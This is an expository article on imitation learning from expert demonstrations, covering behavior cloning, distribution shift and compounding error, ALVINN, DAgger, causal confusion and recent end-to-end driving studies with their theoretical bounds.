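# Imitation learning from expert demonstrations: how it works, where it falls short, and the adversarial and observation-only methods

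## Why machines are taught by demonstration

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill by copying recorded behavior from a source that already has the skill. The program might steer a car, move a robot arm, play a video game or write replies in a chat. Researchers call the source of the behavior the *expert*, or demonstrator, and it does not have to be a person. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes a neural network that copied a factory-scheduling algorithm and then handled much larger problems. The expert does not have to be the best possible at the task either, though its skill matters a great deal.

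Imitation learning has two older alternatives. Engineers can write the behavior down as rules, but *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, 2023) points out that this takes time and coding skill, and that it is very hard to write rules for every situation in a setting like road traffic. Engineers can also write a score for good behavior and let the program learn by practice what raises it. The argument for imitation is based mostly on the problems with this second method.

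### A robot, a cup and a shelf

When a robot arm moves a cup from a table to a shelf, the *state* at each moment is everything about the situation that matters to the task: the angles of the joints, the position of the cup, the height of the shelf, and whether the fingers have closed on the handle. The robot seldom has the full state and works instead from an *observation*, the part its sensors pick up, which may leave out half the cup if the gripper is in the way. Much of the theory treats state and observation as the same thing, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) does so openly. When the missing part matters, a common remedy is to give the program the last few observations along with the current one.

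An *action* is what the robot does next. In the experiments on real robot arms in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an observation combined images from two cameras with readings such as the position of the hand and the forces on it. An action was six numbers giving a small shift of the hand along three directions and a small turn about three axes. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action from an observation. It is usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The policy is normally a neural network with many adjustable numbers, collectively called $\theta$, which change during training.

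Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ of states and actions. The number of steps in the task is the *horizon*, $H$. If the arm chooses a new action ten times a second and needs twenty seconds for the cup, $H$ is 200. Liu and colleagues cut off each attempt after 300 steps. A *demonstration* is a trajectory in which the expert chooses the actions. The most direct way to get one is teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot with a joystick or similar device while a computer logs each state and the action the person chose.

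The score also has a name. A *reward function* $r(s,a)$ gives a number to each step, and *reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error to make the expected total

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

as large as possible. In imitation learning the reward does not quite disappear. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, set the problem up in the standard way: a reward exists, and the learner's failure is the gap between the expert's total and its own, but the learner never sees the reward and has only the demonstrations to go by.

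### The trouble with scores

Turning a description of what the robot should do with the cup into a reward function is harder than writing the description, and Rajaraman and colleagues give this difficulty as the basic motive for imitation. The obvious reward is 1 when the cup stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise, but a robot can earn that by slamming the cup down or sweeping three others off the shelf to make room. If the designer adds penalties for force and for disturbing the other cups, they then have to decide how many broken cups equal a minute's delay. Someone who can't answer that question can still demonstrate putting a cup on a shelf a few times. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists driving and conversation as other activities that experts can demonstrate but for which a good reward is hard to design.

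Even a simple yes-or-no reward takes some work, because robots have no sensor for "cup on shelf". *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how one team built such a reward for real robot arms that inserted memory cards and assembled furniture. Operators drove the robot by hand to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, and the team trained an image classifier to tell them apart, adding examples where it made mistakes. For grasping tasks, they also subtracted a little reward for gripper movements so that the robot would not open and close its gripper needlessly. Collecting the examples took only around five minutes per task, but people had to perform the task to create its reward, which makes learning directly from their demonstrations seem simpler.

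A score can also be easy to write but reward the wrong behavior. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, warn that any method that optimizes a reward may exploit it in ways the designer did not want. Suppose the designer tries to guide the arm by giving 1 point for every step the cup spends within five centimeters of the shelf, and 50 points for setting it down, which ends the attempt. A robot that sets the cup down promptly scores a little over 50, while one that holds it near the shelf for the remaining 150 steps scores 150. Reinforcement learning, if it works, will teach the robot to hover. A robot that simply copies the expert avoids this problem because it isn't trying to maximize a score.

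Then there is the practice itself. Uncontrolled movements can damage a real robot or whatever stands near it, as Liu and colleagues note, and some robots work next to people. And practice may teach nothing at all. A basic reinforcement learning method changes the policy in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)\, R_t^i ,$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts and $R_t^i$ is the reward that attempt $i$ collected from step $t$ onward. In words: make each action more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. If no attempt has ever succeeded and only success pays, every $R_t^i$ is zero, the whole sum is zero, and the policy stays exactly as it was. Success by luck is not something to wait for, either. If the cup needs twenty right choices in a row and a random choice is right one time in five, the odds are about one in a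 hundred trillion.

Experiments support this. On robot-hand tasks, *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) reports that rewarding only task completion mostly failed, and that pure reinforcement learning produced unnatural-looking movements. In the 2024 work on robot arms, reinforcement learning with no human help scored 0% on all three tasks in the comparison: inserting a memory card, fitting a car dashboard panel and flipping an object in a pan. With demonstrations and live corrections from an operator, it scored 100% on all three. Reinforcement learning from scratch had the same problem in the video game Minecraft.

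How a learner uses demonstrations also matters. Liu and colleagues compared two reinforcement learners on real robots, with the objects starting in the same place every time. One began with 20 demonstrations in its memory. The other had a single demonstration, but the system could steer the robot's hand back whenever it strayed more than two centimeters from the demonstrated path. The tasks were inserting a plug, hanging up a hanger and hanging up a spoon. After equal training time, the learner with 20 demonstrations succeeded in 0 of 50 trials and the guided one in 50 of 50.

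These winners are hybrids, though, which used human behavior to start reinforcement learning and then optimized a reward. Pure copying did worse on the three tasks of the 2024 comparison, reaching 12%, 35% and 46% with 200 demonstrations each. So the results are good evidence that demonstrations solve the problem of reaching a first success, but they give little support to the idea that copying alone is the best use of demonstrations. Gammelli and colleagues advise considering reinforcement learning where practice is easy to get, for instance where a good simulator exists. Imitation is useful where nobody has a trustworthy reward or where enough practice isn't feasible.

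### Behavior cloning

The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behavior cloning*. It is ordinary supervised learning, the fitting of a function to examples with known answers; here the state is the question and the expert's action is the answer. The programmer cuts the trajectories into $M$ separate pairs $(s_i, a_i)$. For a given $\theta$, the probability that the policy would have chosen all the recorded actions is the product of the $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$. A product of thousands of small numbers is awkward to compute with, so one takes the logarithm, which turns it into a sum and leaves the best $\theta$ where it was:

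$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

If the policy gives probability 0.5 to what the expert did, that pair contributes −0.69. At probability 0.01 it contributes −4.6, so there is a lot to gain from repairing the places where the policy all but rules out the expert's choice. In practice the computer goes through the pairs in small random batches and adjusts $\theta$ a little after each. (Supervised fine-tuning of language models maximizes the same sum, with pieces of text as the actions.)

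Replacing the robot's own attempts with the expert's in the reinforcement learning formula above, and setting every $R$ to 1, gives the direction in which behavior cloning moves the policy, up to a constant factor. Behavior cloning therefore treats every recorded action as equally good, including mistakes.

The logarithmic loss (the sum above with its sign reversed) fits a whole distribution over actions. If the expert passed an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the best policy does the same. Rajaraman and colleagues note that minimizing this loss reproduces the expert's observed action frequencies in every recorded state. Squared error, $\lVert a - \mu_\theta(s) \rVert^2$, is a common choice for continuous actions such as hand movements. It fits a single action $\mu_\theta(s)$ per state, and in this example the action that minimizes it is the average of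 left and right, which leads straight into the obstacle.

Multiplying the probabilities also treats the pairs as independent. Santana acknowledges that this is a simplification, since it ignores how consecutive steps are connected. It would do no harm in sorting photographs, because the label a program gives one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. But the robot's action determines the state it faces a tenth of a second later.

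### What the learner has access to

Behavior cloning needs only recorded demonstrations. Training happens on a computer, so a robot arm doesn't have to move until training ends. Other methods require more, and *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) classifies imitation methods partly by their requirements.

Some methods also need *environment interaction*, which means the learner practices on the real robot or in a simulator in addition to studying the recordings. It still receives no reward, but it sees the results of its own actions and can compare its trajectories with the expert's. A policy that matches the expert's choices almost perfectly on the recorded data may still drop the cup, and the learner can discover this only through practice. Rajaraman and colleagues also analyze a more favorable setting in which the learner knows exactly how each action changes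 the state, as it would with a perfect simulator.

One way to use demonstrations is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from them and then trains a policy on it. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of driving across a city. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction, whereas an inferred reward might capture a preference for fast roads with few stop signs, which also applies to streets the expert never used. However, many rewards fit the same behavior, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, so these methods need a further principle to choose among the candidates.

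The most demanding arrangement is *interactive imitation learning*, where the expert stays available during training. When the robot tries to shelve the cup and gets into an odd position, the expert supplies the action that would have been right there. The original recordings lack this information, but providing it is tiring, and Zare and colleagues report that frequent queries lead to late or inaccurate answers. In some versions, the expert takes over only when things go wrong but still has to watch all the time. In others, the robot asks for help when a state looks unfamiliar or risky.

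### Four assumptions

Behavior cloning from a file of recordings is a reasonable plan as long as four things are true.

Imitation depends on the learner meeting situations like those in the recordings. A skilled operator brings the gripper to the cup the same way nearly every time, so the recordings contain no example of a gripper that has arrived two centimeters too far left. Sooner or later the copied policy will be slightly off, which puts it in a state for which it has no example. This mismatch between the training data and what the learner meets when it acts is called *distribution shift*. If the unfamiliar state leads to a worse action, and that action leads to an even less familiar state, the result is *compounding error*.

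Good demonstrations have to be practical to collect. Each one takes an operator's time, often on special equipment. Collecting more of them may not help. In the 2024 robot-arm study, cloned policies for the object-flipping task succeeded 47% of the time when trained on 20 demonstrations and 46% when trained on 200.

Imitation learning depends on the quality of the expert's demonstrations. Santana observes that human operators overshoot, hesitate and move jerkily, and that even a perfect copy reproduces these flaws. In the 2024 study, policies that copied the operators' behavior, including their corrections in most tasks, took 9.6 seconds per task on average. The reinforcement learner, whose training favored speed, took 5.4 seconds. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that imitation does not generally aim to outperform the expert, although some methods try.

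Finally, the data must include the expert's actions. Teleoperation records them automatically, but most footage of people putting cups on shelves does not include them. *A Dual Approach to Imitation Learning from Observations with Offline Datasets* (2024) gives the typical example of tutorial videos, which show what happened but not the commands that would make a robot do the same. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use "demonstrations" only for data with actions and call the rest "observations". Behavior cloning cannot be used with observations alone, because there is no $a_i$ to put into $\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$.

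## Cars taught by human drivers

Distribution shift was already a practical problem for ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a neural network that Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built in the late 1980s to steer a Chevrolet van. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, calls ALVINN the seminal work on imitation learning.

### ALVINN

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a network whose main input was a 30-by-32-pixel camera image, supplemented by an even coarser image from a laser range finder. These inputs fed 29 hidden units, and 45 output units represented steering directions from hard left to hard right. Pomerleau trained this version on 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes, not yet on human driving. He calculated the correct steering for each scene from geometry, as the curve that would bring the vehicle to the middle of the road seven meters ahead.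 The network then drove a van along a 400-meter path through the campus woods at half a meter per second, slower than walking pace.

Drawing the scenes took about six hours of computer time, and a network trained on gentle bends had trouble with a sharp one. So Pomerleau replaced the drawings with data from a human driver. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the method in use by 1991, in which a person drove the van at about four miles per hour while the network trained on the camera images, with the person's steering as the answer. The network no longer used the range finder and had shrunk to 960 input pixels, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs, with fewer than 5,000 connections. Its target was a smooth bump of activity around the driver's steering direction, $e^{-d^2/10}$ for a unit $d$ places away, so two slightly different views of the road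 called for only slightly different outputs.

A good driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the network never trains on the view from a meter too far left, or on the steering that would bring the van back. Pomerleau warned in 1988 that the network would need examples of returning to the middle after a mistake. The driver could weave on purpose to provide them, but the network would then learn to weave too.

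Pomerleau used software to create the missing views. It made 14 more images from each camera image, seven shifted to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimeters, so the outermost images showed the road as it would look from 1.75 meters off course. To keep the perspective right, the software moved pixels at the bottom of the image, which show nearby ground, further than those at the top. It also changed the driver's steering direction for each image to account for the shift.

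The network could also forget what it had learned about bends while driving on a long straight stretch. To prevent this, the program kept a stock of 200 road scenes. Each time it added 15 new scenes, it removed the ten that the network already handled best and five chosen at random. About 50 rounds of this took five minutes. Afterwards the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, on a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. It drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or it reached a difficult intersection.

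The trick works because Pomerleau knew which mistake to expect. A van following an empty road drifts left or right, and simple geometry is enough to work out the view from the shifted position and the steering needed to return. Generating the view from a car that has entered a busy junction at the wrong angle is much harder, and anticipating every such error is harder still.

### How a small error becomes a large one

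Almost twenty years later, Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much distribution shift can hurt a learner's performance. Let each step of a task have a cost between 0 and 1, and let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$ over $H$ steps. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. Behavior cloning makes this error small. If the learner's actions didn't affect which states came next, it would make $\varepsilon H$ mistakes on average.

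But they do have an effect. As long as the learner has agreed with the expert at every step, it is in a state that the expert could have reached, and the training error still applies. Write $\varepsilon_t$ for the error probability at step $t$, so that the $\varepsilon_t$ average to $\varepsilon$. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is then at most $\varepsilon_t$. From there on the training error guarantees nothing, so assume the worst: a cost of 1 at that step and at all those that remain, $H - t + 1$ in all. Adding up over the possible times of the first disagreement gives

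$$C(\text{learner}) - C(\text{expert}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon_t\,(H-t+1) \;\le\; H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t \;=\; \varepsilon H^2 .$$

One factor of $H$ counts the chances to make a first error, and the other counts the steps that the error can spoil.

Take $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 100$, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions per second. If the learner never recovers from a first error, step $t$ is bad whenever an error has happened by then, which has probability $1 - 0.99^t$. The expected number of bad steps is

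$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^t\right) \approx 37 .$$

If something corrects each error at once, the expected number of bad steps is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$. The same 99% accuracy can thus mean one bad step or about a third of the drive spent off the road. The bound gives 100 here, which is uninformative because the drive has only 100 steps. The quadratic growth is easier to see on shorter drives. Without recovery, a 10-step drive has 0.53 bad steps on average and a 20-step drive has 1.97, nearly four times as many.

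Cloning does better than this bound on many tasks. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight: on some problems, the total error does grow with the square of the horizon. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need*, have since reopened the question of when this growth is unavoidable.

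### DAgger

The method that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It is the standard example of interactive imitation learning, and it goes like this:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner clones the recording.
2. The learner performs the task itself, and the program stores the states that it reaches.
3. The expert supplies the action that it would have taken in each of those states. In a driving game, the person turns the wheel as they would wish to steer, and the computer records this but carries out the learner's choice.
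4. The new pairs join all the old ones, and the learner trains again on the whole collection. Then the process returns to step 2.

After the last round, one keeps the policy that does best in validation. Keeping the data from earlier rounds stops the learner from forgetting situations it has already mastered. In an optional variant, the expert takes some of the actions in the early rounds, with a probability that falls toward zero, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that no decent policy would visit.

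The collection now covers the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to, which changes the guarantee. Here $\varepsilon$ is the rate of disagreement on states that *the learner* visits, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the learner drives the first $k$ steps and the expert drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later adds at most $u$, and only if the two disagree at that step. Moving it from the start to the end takes $H$ such changes, so the extra cost is at most $u\varepsilon H$.

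The strength of this guarantee depends on $u$. On a wide road, a bad turn of the wheel takes a second or two to correct, however long the trip, so the total grows only in proportion to $H$. On a mountain road with no barrier, the same mistake can end the trip, so $u$ may be as large as $H$, and the guarantee is then no better than the one for cloning. DAgger therefore needs errors to be recoverable. It also needs a learner that can match the expert in all these extra states, which is harder than matching the expert's own drives.

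Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off anywhere. The learner was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image. With cloning, the kart fell off three to four times per lap by Bagnell's account, and more laps from the human expert did not help because the laps were all much alike. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. Both methods used the same linear function, so the problem with cloning was its training data.

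In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a planning program with full access to the state of the game. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the cloned Mario had no example of what to do when pressed against one and would get stuck there. DAgger's rounds supplied such examples. Its best policies travelled an average of 2,980 units per stage out of roughly 4,250, or 3,030 when the expert kept partial control in early rounds. This beat the alternatives in the comparison, but it is only about 70% of the way through stages that an average human player finds fairly easy.

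DAgger takes up the expert's time and, in a real car, can be dangerous. Twenty rounds of kart racing required about 20,000 steering labels, which the expert had to give while the kart went somewhere they would not have taken it. On a public road, someone would have to sit in a car steered by a half-trained network and indicate what they would do instead. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) note in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a learner gets into during training. These problems are much smaller when the expert is a program, as in Mario, or another neural network, as in on-policy distillation, a relative of DAgger used for language models.

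Bagnell also describes a flying robot that learned by this method to pass between the trees of a dense forest nearly as well as a human pilot. When it failed, it would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. Adding memory to the policy could prevent this, but a policy given more information about the past can drive worse.

### When more information makes a worse driver

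De Haan and colleagues explain *causal confusion* with the example of a car whose camera shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Behavior cloning trains a network to predict the driver's actions using anything in the image that helps, so the network learns to brake when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking. If the same network is trained on the same data with the dashboard covered, it has to rely on what is in the road, such as a pedestrian, and it drives well.

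The rule "brake if the light is on" is almost always right on the training data. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second and the driver brakes for three seconds in every minute. The rule is wrong for only two pictures out of 600, the one where the driver starts to brake and the one where the driver stops, so its accuracy is 99.7%. On the road, a car following this rule never brakes, because the light never comes on. New recordings of the same driver would not expose the mistake, since the light would still go with the braking. Exposing it would require an intervention, such as switching the light on by hand and seeing whether the driver brakes.

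To test how general the effect is, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the learner's input in five standard simulated tasks. In the Atari games, this action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as ordinary policies, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better than the ordinary policies did, but played worse.

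They found the same pattern in earlier driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's driving in unseen recordings more accurately than one that did not. But it drove about half as far, needed 2.9 interventions on average against 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4. Results varied widely between runs, especially for collisions, so the exact ratios mean little. The reversal matters more, because people usually choose between two models by keeping the one with the lower error on held-out data, which here would have picked the worse driver.

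As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues trained one network with random subsets of its inputs blanked out, then tried different subsets in the task itself and kept the one that earned the most reward. In two simple control tasks, a few tens of attempts were enough to find the right inputs. They acknowledge that they validated the method only in simplified settings, and it requires a reward and practice, which cloning was supposed to avoid. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses only the most common case, in which a learner repeats the previous action, but its method does not require practice.

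Another approach is to leave out the car's past motion, as Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) did in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, because it can make the future too easy for the network to predict. They kept the current acceleration, which, much like a brake light, may reveal that the driver is already braking. However, a car without memory can't account for obstacles it no longer sees, as happened with the flying robot and the tree.

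### An expert who sees too much

The learner can have information it should ignore, as with the brake light, but it can also lack information that the expert acts on. This second problem is common in simulators, where human driving is expensive to collect, so researchers write an expert program instead. The program reads the exact position and speed of every car and pedestrian from the simulator, while the learner that imitates it has only cameras and similar sensors.

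When such an expert brakes for a child hidden behind a parked van, the learner's recording shows a car braking for no visible reason. In another recording, the car passes the same van on the same kind of street without braking. No rule based on the images can reproduce both actions. A subtler problem is that the expert knows exact speeds, so it can drive through a gap in traffic with almost no margin. A learner that copies this while guessing the speeds from images will sometimes crash.

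Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, measured the effect in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They changed the expert to ignore road users and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view, drive slower at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room for oncoming cars at unprotected turns. Then they trained the same learner on equal amounts of data from the old expert and the new one. With the new expert's data, the learner's driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for infractions, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on routes of about two kilometers, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on routes of about 150 meters. The expert's score stayed the same, so the gain came from demonstrations that were easier to copy.

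Nguyen and colleagues also found that their learner, which received a target point on the route ahead, steered toward it too strongly, sometimes into other traffic. Redesigning the network reduced its reliance on this shortcut and raised the overall score, but the car then left its route more often. Steering toward the target point had been bringing the car back after errors, even though nobody had demonstrated that kind of recovery.

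A human expert driving a real car also has information the learner lacks, from turning their head or hearing a siren. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study the general case in which a learner cannot match the expert everywhere, so some mistakes are unavoidable. They argue that the learner has to interact with the environment, because recordings alone don't determine which mistakes it should make.

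### Adding a reward for not crashing

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had enough recordings to test whether a large amount of data alone would solve these problems. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, split into 6.4 million ten-second training segments. Their policies received the positions of other road users, the road layout, the traffic lights and the intended route, rather than camera images.

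Most driving is uneventful, so the team also needed to identify the hard segments. They re-simulated segments with an existing Waymo planner and trained a classifier to predict which ones would end in a collision or a near miss. This let them train and test on the hardest 1%, 10% or 50% of segments.

They then compared imitation with a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning, which they call BC-SAC. The mixture maximizes

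$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{recordings}}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s)\right],$$

where $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less and $\lambda$ sets the weight of imitation. The reward $R$ is deliberately crude. It is zero in normal driving and turns negative when the car comes within a meter of another vehicle or of the edge of the road. Nobody had to define good driving, because the imitation term took care of that. In familiar situations both terms guide the policy, and in unfamiliar ones the reward does most of the work.

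The comparison included two other methods. SAC is reinforcement learning with the same reward and no imitation. MGAIL is an adversarial imitation method, which practices in the simulator but has no reward for safety. Lu and colleagues counted a segment as a failure if the car hit something or left the road at any point. These are the results for policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments, where every method did best on the difficult tests:

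| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all segments | Distance relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 97% |
| SAC | 4.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, BC-SAC failed less than half as often as behavior cloning and 38% less often than MGAIL. MGAIL achieved about half of the improvement over cloning, which suggests that practice matters as much as the reward does. In exchange for safety, BC-SAC covered 12% less ground than the human drivers. A small extra reward for progress recovered much of that distance with little harm to safety.

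On ordinary driving, the case for the reward is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Over all segments, MGAIL failed slightly less often than BC-SAC, though the difference is within the variation between training runs. The simulator also makes the comparison less reliable, because it replayed the recorded movements of other road users, who could not react as real ones might, such as by braking behind the car. In a sample of 40 BC-SAC failures, 15 were collisions in which a replayed road user ran into a car that was no longer where the human driver had been, compared with 6 of 40 for MGAIL.

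### Training on logs alone, 2025–2026

More data does help. Naumann and colleagues at NVIDIA trained networks on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries and found that larger networks improved faster once data was plentiful. Waymo reports in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) that results also improve with scale in *closed-loop* tests, where the car follows the policy's decisions and the next observation depends on where it went. An *open-loop* test only compares the policy's plan with a recording or scores the plan from a recorded position.

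But the logs contain few turns. In NVIDIA's collection, turns made up only 5.2% of the data, while lane keeping made up 91.8%. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested the leading end-to-end models, in which a single system goes from sensor input to a planned path, in November 2026 and found that they failed on turns. Developers compare these models mainly on NAVSIM, which takes a moment from a human drive and scores the model's plan for the next four seconds. On turns in NAVSIM, though, four of the models succeeded 86–95% of the time.

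Gao and colleagues then had six models drive 269 turns in three simulators built from real recordings. Under a more lenient rule, the models passed 36% of the turns on average, and none passed more than 68% in any simulator. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%. In most failures, the car ran off the road or never took the turn, and only about one failure in ten was an at-fault collision with another vehicle.

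Gao and colleagues measured this gap between the expert's states and the learner's own for one model. At the human driver's positions inside a junction, the model's plan strayed more than half a meter from the human path in 2–3% of frames. When the model drove on from its own positions, this rose to 12%. The error rate measured on the human driving logs therefore understated the rate when the model was driving by a factor of four or more.

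They also found out which errors mattered by nudging the car at the entrance to junctions that a model normally handled. Moving the car five centimeters sideways caused 1 failure in 176 runs, but turning it four degrees toward the model's vulnerable side made it fail between a fifth and a third of the turns. Conversely, rotating each plan to cancel the car's current heading error, usually by less than two degrees, rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, while rotating it by the same angle in a random direction rescued 3.

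Distribution shift explains only part of the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, adds that plans that differ from the human's but are just as good often score worse in open-loop tests, and that closed-loop results depend on details of the simulator and of the controller that turns a plan into steering. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) points to plans that lie close to the recorded positions but are hard for a real controller to follow. Making the planned paths easier to follow was enough to win a closed-loop driving challenge on one of the simulators that Gao and colleagues used.

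Even so, several groups have gone back to DAgger, using simulators instead of public roads and programs instead of human experts. In *Lao Siji* (2026), a teacher program with a map supplies the corrections. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) starts from a driving model whose own driving included far more near-collisions than its training data. Further training on situations from its own driving raised its score by 5.3 points on the short CARLA routes that Nguyen and colleagues also used. *PerlAD* (2026) builds a simplified simulation from the driving logs and uses it to train the policy by reinforcement learning.

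Gao and colleagues retrained 5% of an open-source lane-keeping system that was not designed for sharp turns. In the simulator used for training, it passed 19% of turns at first, 51% after training on logs, and 76% after DAgger. More than half of the total gain therefore came from ordinary logs. In the two simulators where it had not trained, its pass rate rose from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47%. Leaving out the examples labelled at positions the policy itself had reached lowered the three final results by 9, 14 and 15 percentage points.

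They also tried a modern version of Pomerleau's shifted images. They pushed the car off its line at a turn, recorded its return, and trained the policy further on these recoveries. The policy then handled 23 of 27 artificial pushes, compared with 14 for a policy trained equally long without the recoveries. On undisturbed turns, it did no better than the other policy in any of the three simulators.

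## Tests of whether small errors must grow

Ross and Bagnell's bound of $\varepsilon H^2$ describes the worst case for a cloned policy. Theorists have since found that copying errors barely grow with task length under some conditions and grow much faster than $H^2$ under others.

### Counting flawed runs instead of flawed steps

Foster and colleagues analyzed behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss under three conditions. First, the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. Second, some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the expert exactly, which theorists call *realizability*. Third, the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all neural-network policies do.

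Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the learner can choose from, $n$ the number of demonstrations and $R$ the largest total reward that one run can earn. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{learner}) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon does not appear in this formula. If the reward can be as high as 1 at every step, then $R = H$, and the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $H$ instead of $H^2$. If the total reward for a run is at most 1, say for getting a cup onto a shelf, the number does not depend on $H$.

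The older argument reached $H^2$ in two steps. First, $n$ demonstrations reduce the average error per step, $\varepsilon$, to roughly $\log|\Pi|/n$. Second, an error rate of $\varepsilon$ can reduce total reward by up to $\varepsilon H^2$. Neither step can be improved by itself, but no policy is the worst case for both.

For example, suppose a drive has 100 steps and two policies are each wrong on 1% of the expert's steps. The first makes its mistakes at random, so about 63% of drives contain at least one. Its chance of matching ten demonstrations at every step is about one in 23,000, so training would almost certainly reject it in favor of a policy that fits. The second is wrong at every step of one drive in a hundred and right on the rest. It has a 90% chance of matching all ten demonstrations, so training can easily miss the problem. But because it fails on only one drive in a hundred,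 it adds at most one bad step per drive on average.

The new proof therefore counts runs in which the learner and the expert disagree at least once. Let $\rho$ be the probability of such a run. A run with no disagreement earns exactly what the expert earns, so the learner loses at most $R\rho$. Both follow the same path until they first disagree, so $\rho$ is the same whichever of them chooses the actions, and the calculation does not need to account for distribution shift.

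The logarithmic loss suits this way of counting because summing the log-probabilities of a trajectory's actions scores the whole trajectory. A loss that counts wrong steps gives a similar guarantee if training finds a policy that makes no mistakes on the data. If the policy still makes a few, the extra factor of $H$ can return.

It can also return when one of the three conditions fails. If the policy has separate parameters for every step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$. If the expert acts partly at random, the worst case is quadratic again. If no policy in $\Pi$ matches the expert, $H$ may multiply the remaining mismatch. The linear kart driver in the DAgger experiments probably had this last problem.

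Under all three conditions, interactive imitation has no general advantage. Foster and colleagues constructed a problem with two states and two actions in which a single wrong action does little harm, yet any method loses at least a constant times $H/n$, whether or not it can query the expert.

They then tested the prediction on runs of 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure walks by moving its joints, and in the Atari game BeamRider, where a player shoots enemies. The learner had the same network design as the expert, so it could in principle match the expert's performance. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's score did not depend on run length. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the gap between learner and expert stayed about the same in Walker2d as the runs got longer. In BeamRider it shrank slightly, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more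 examples.

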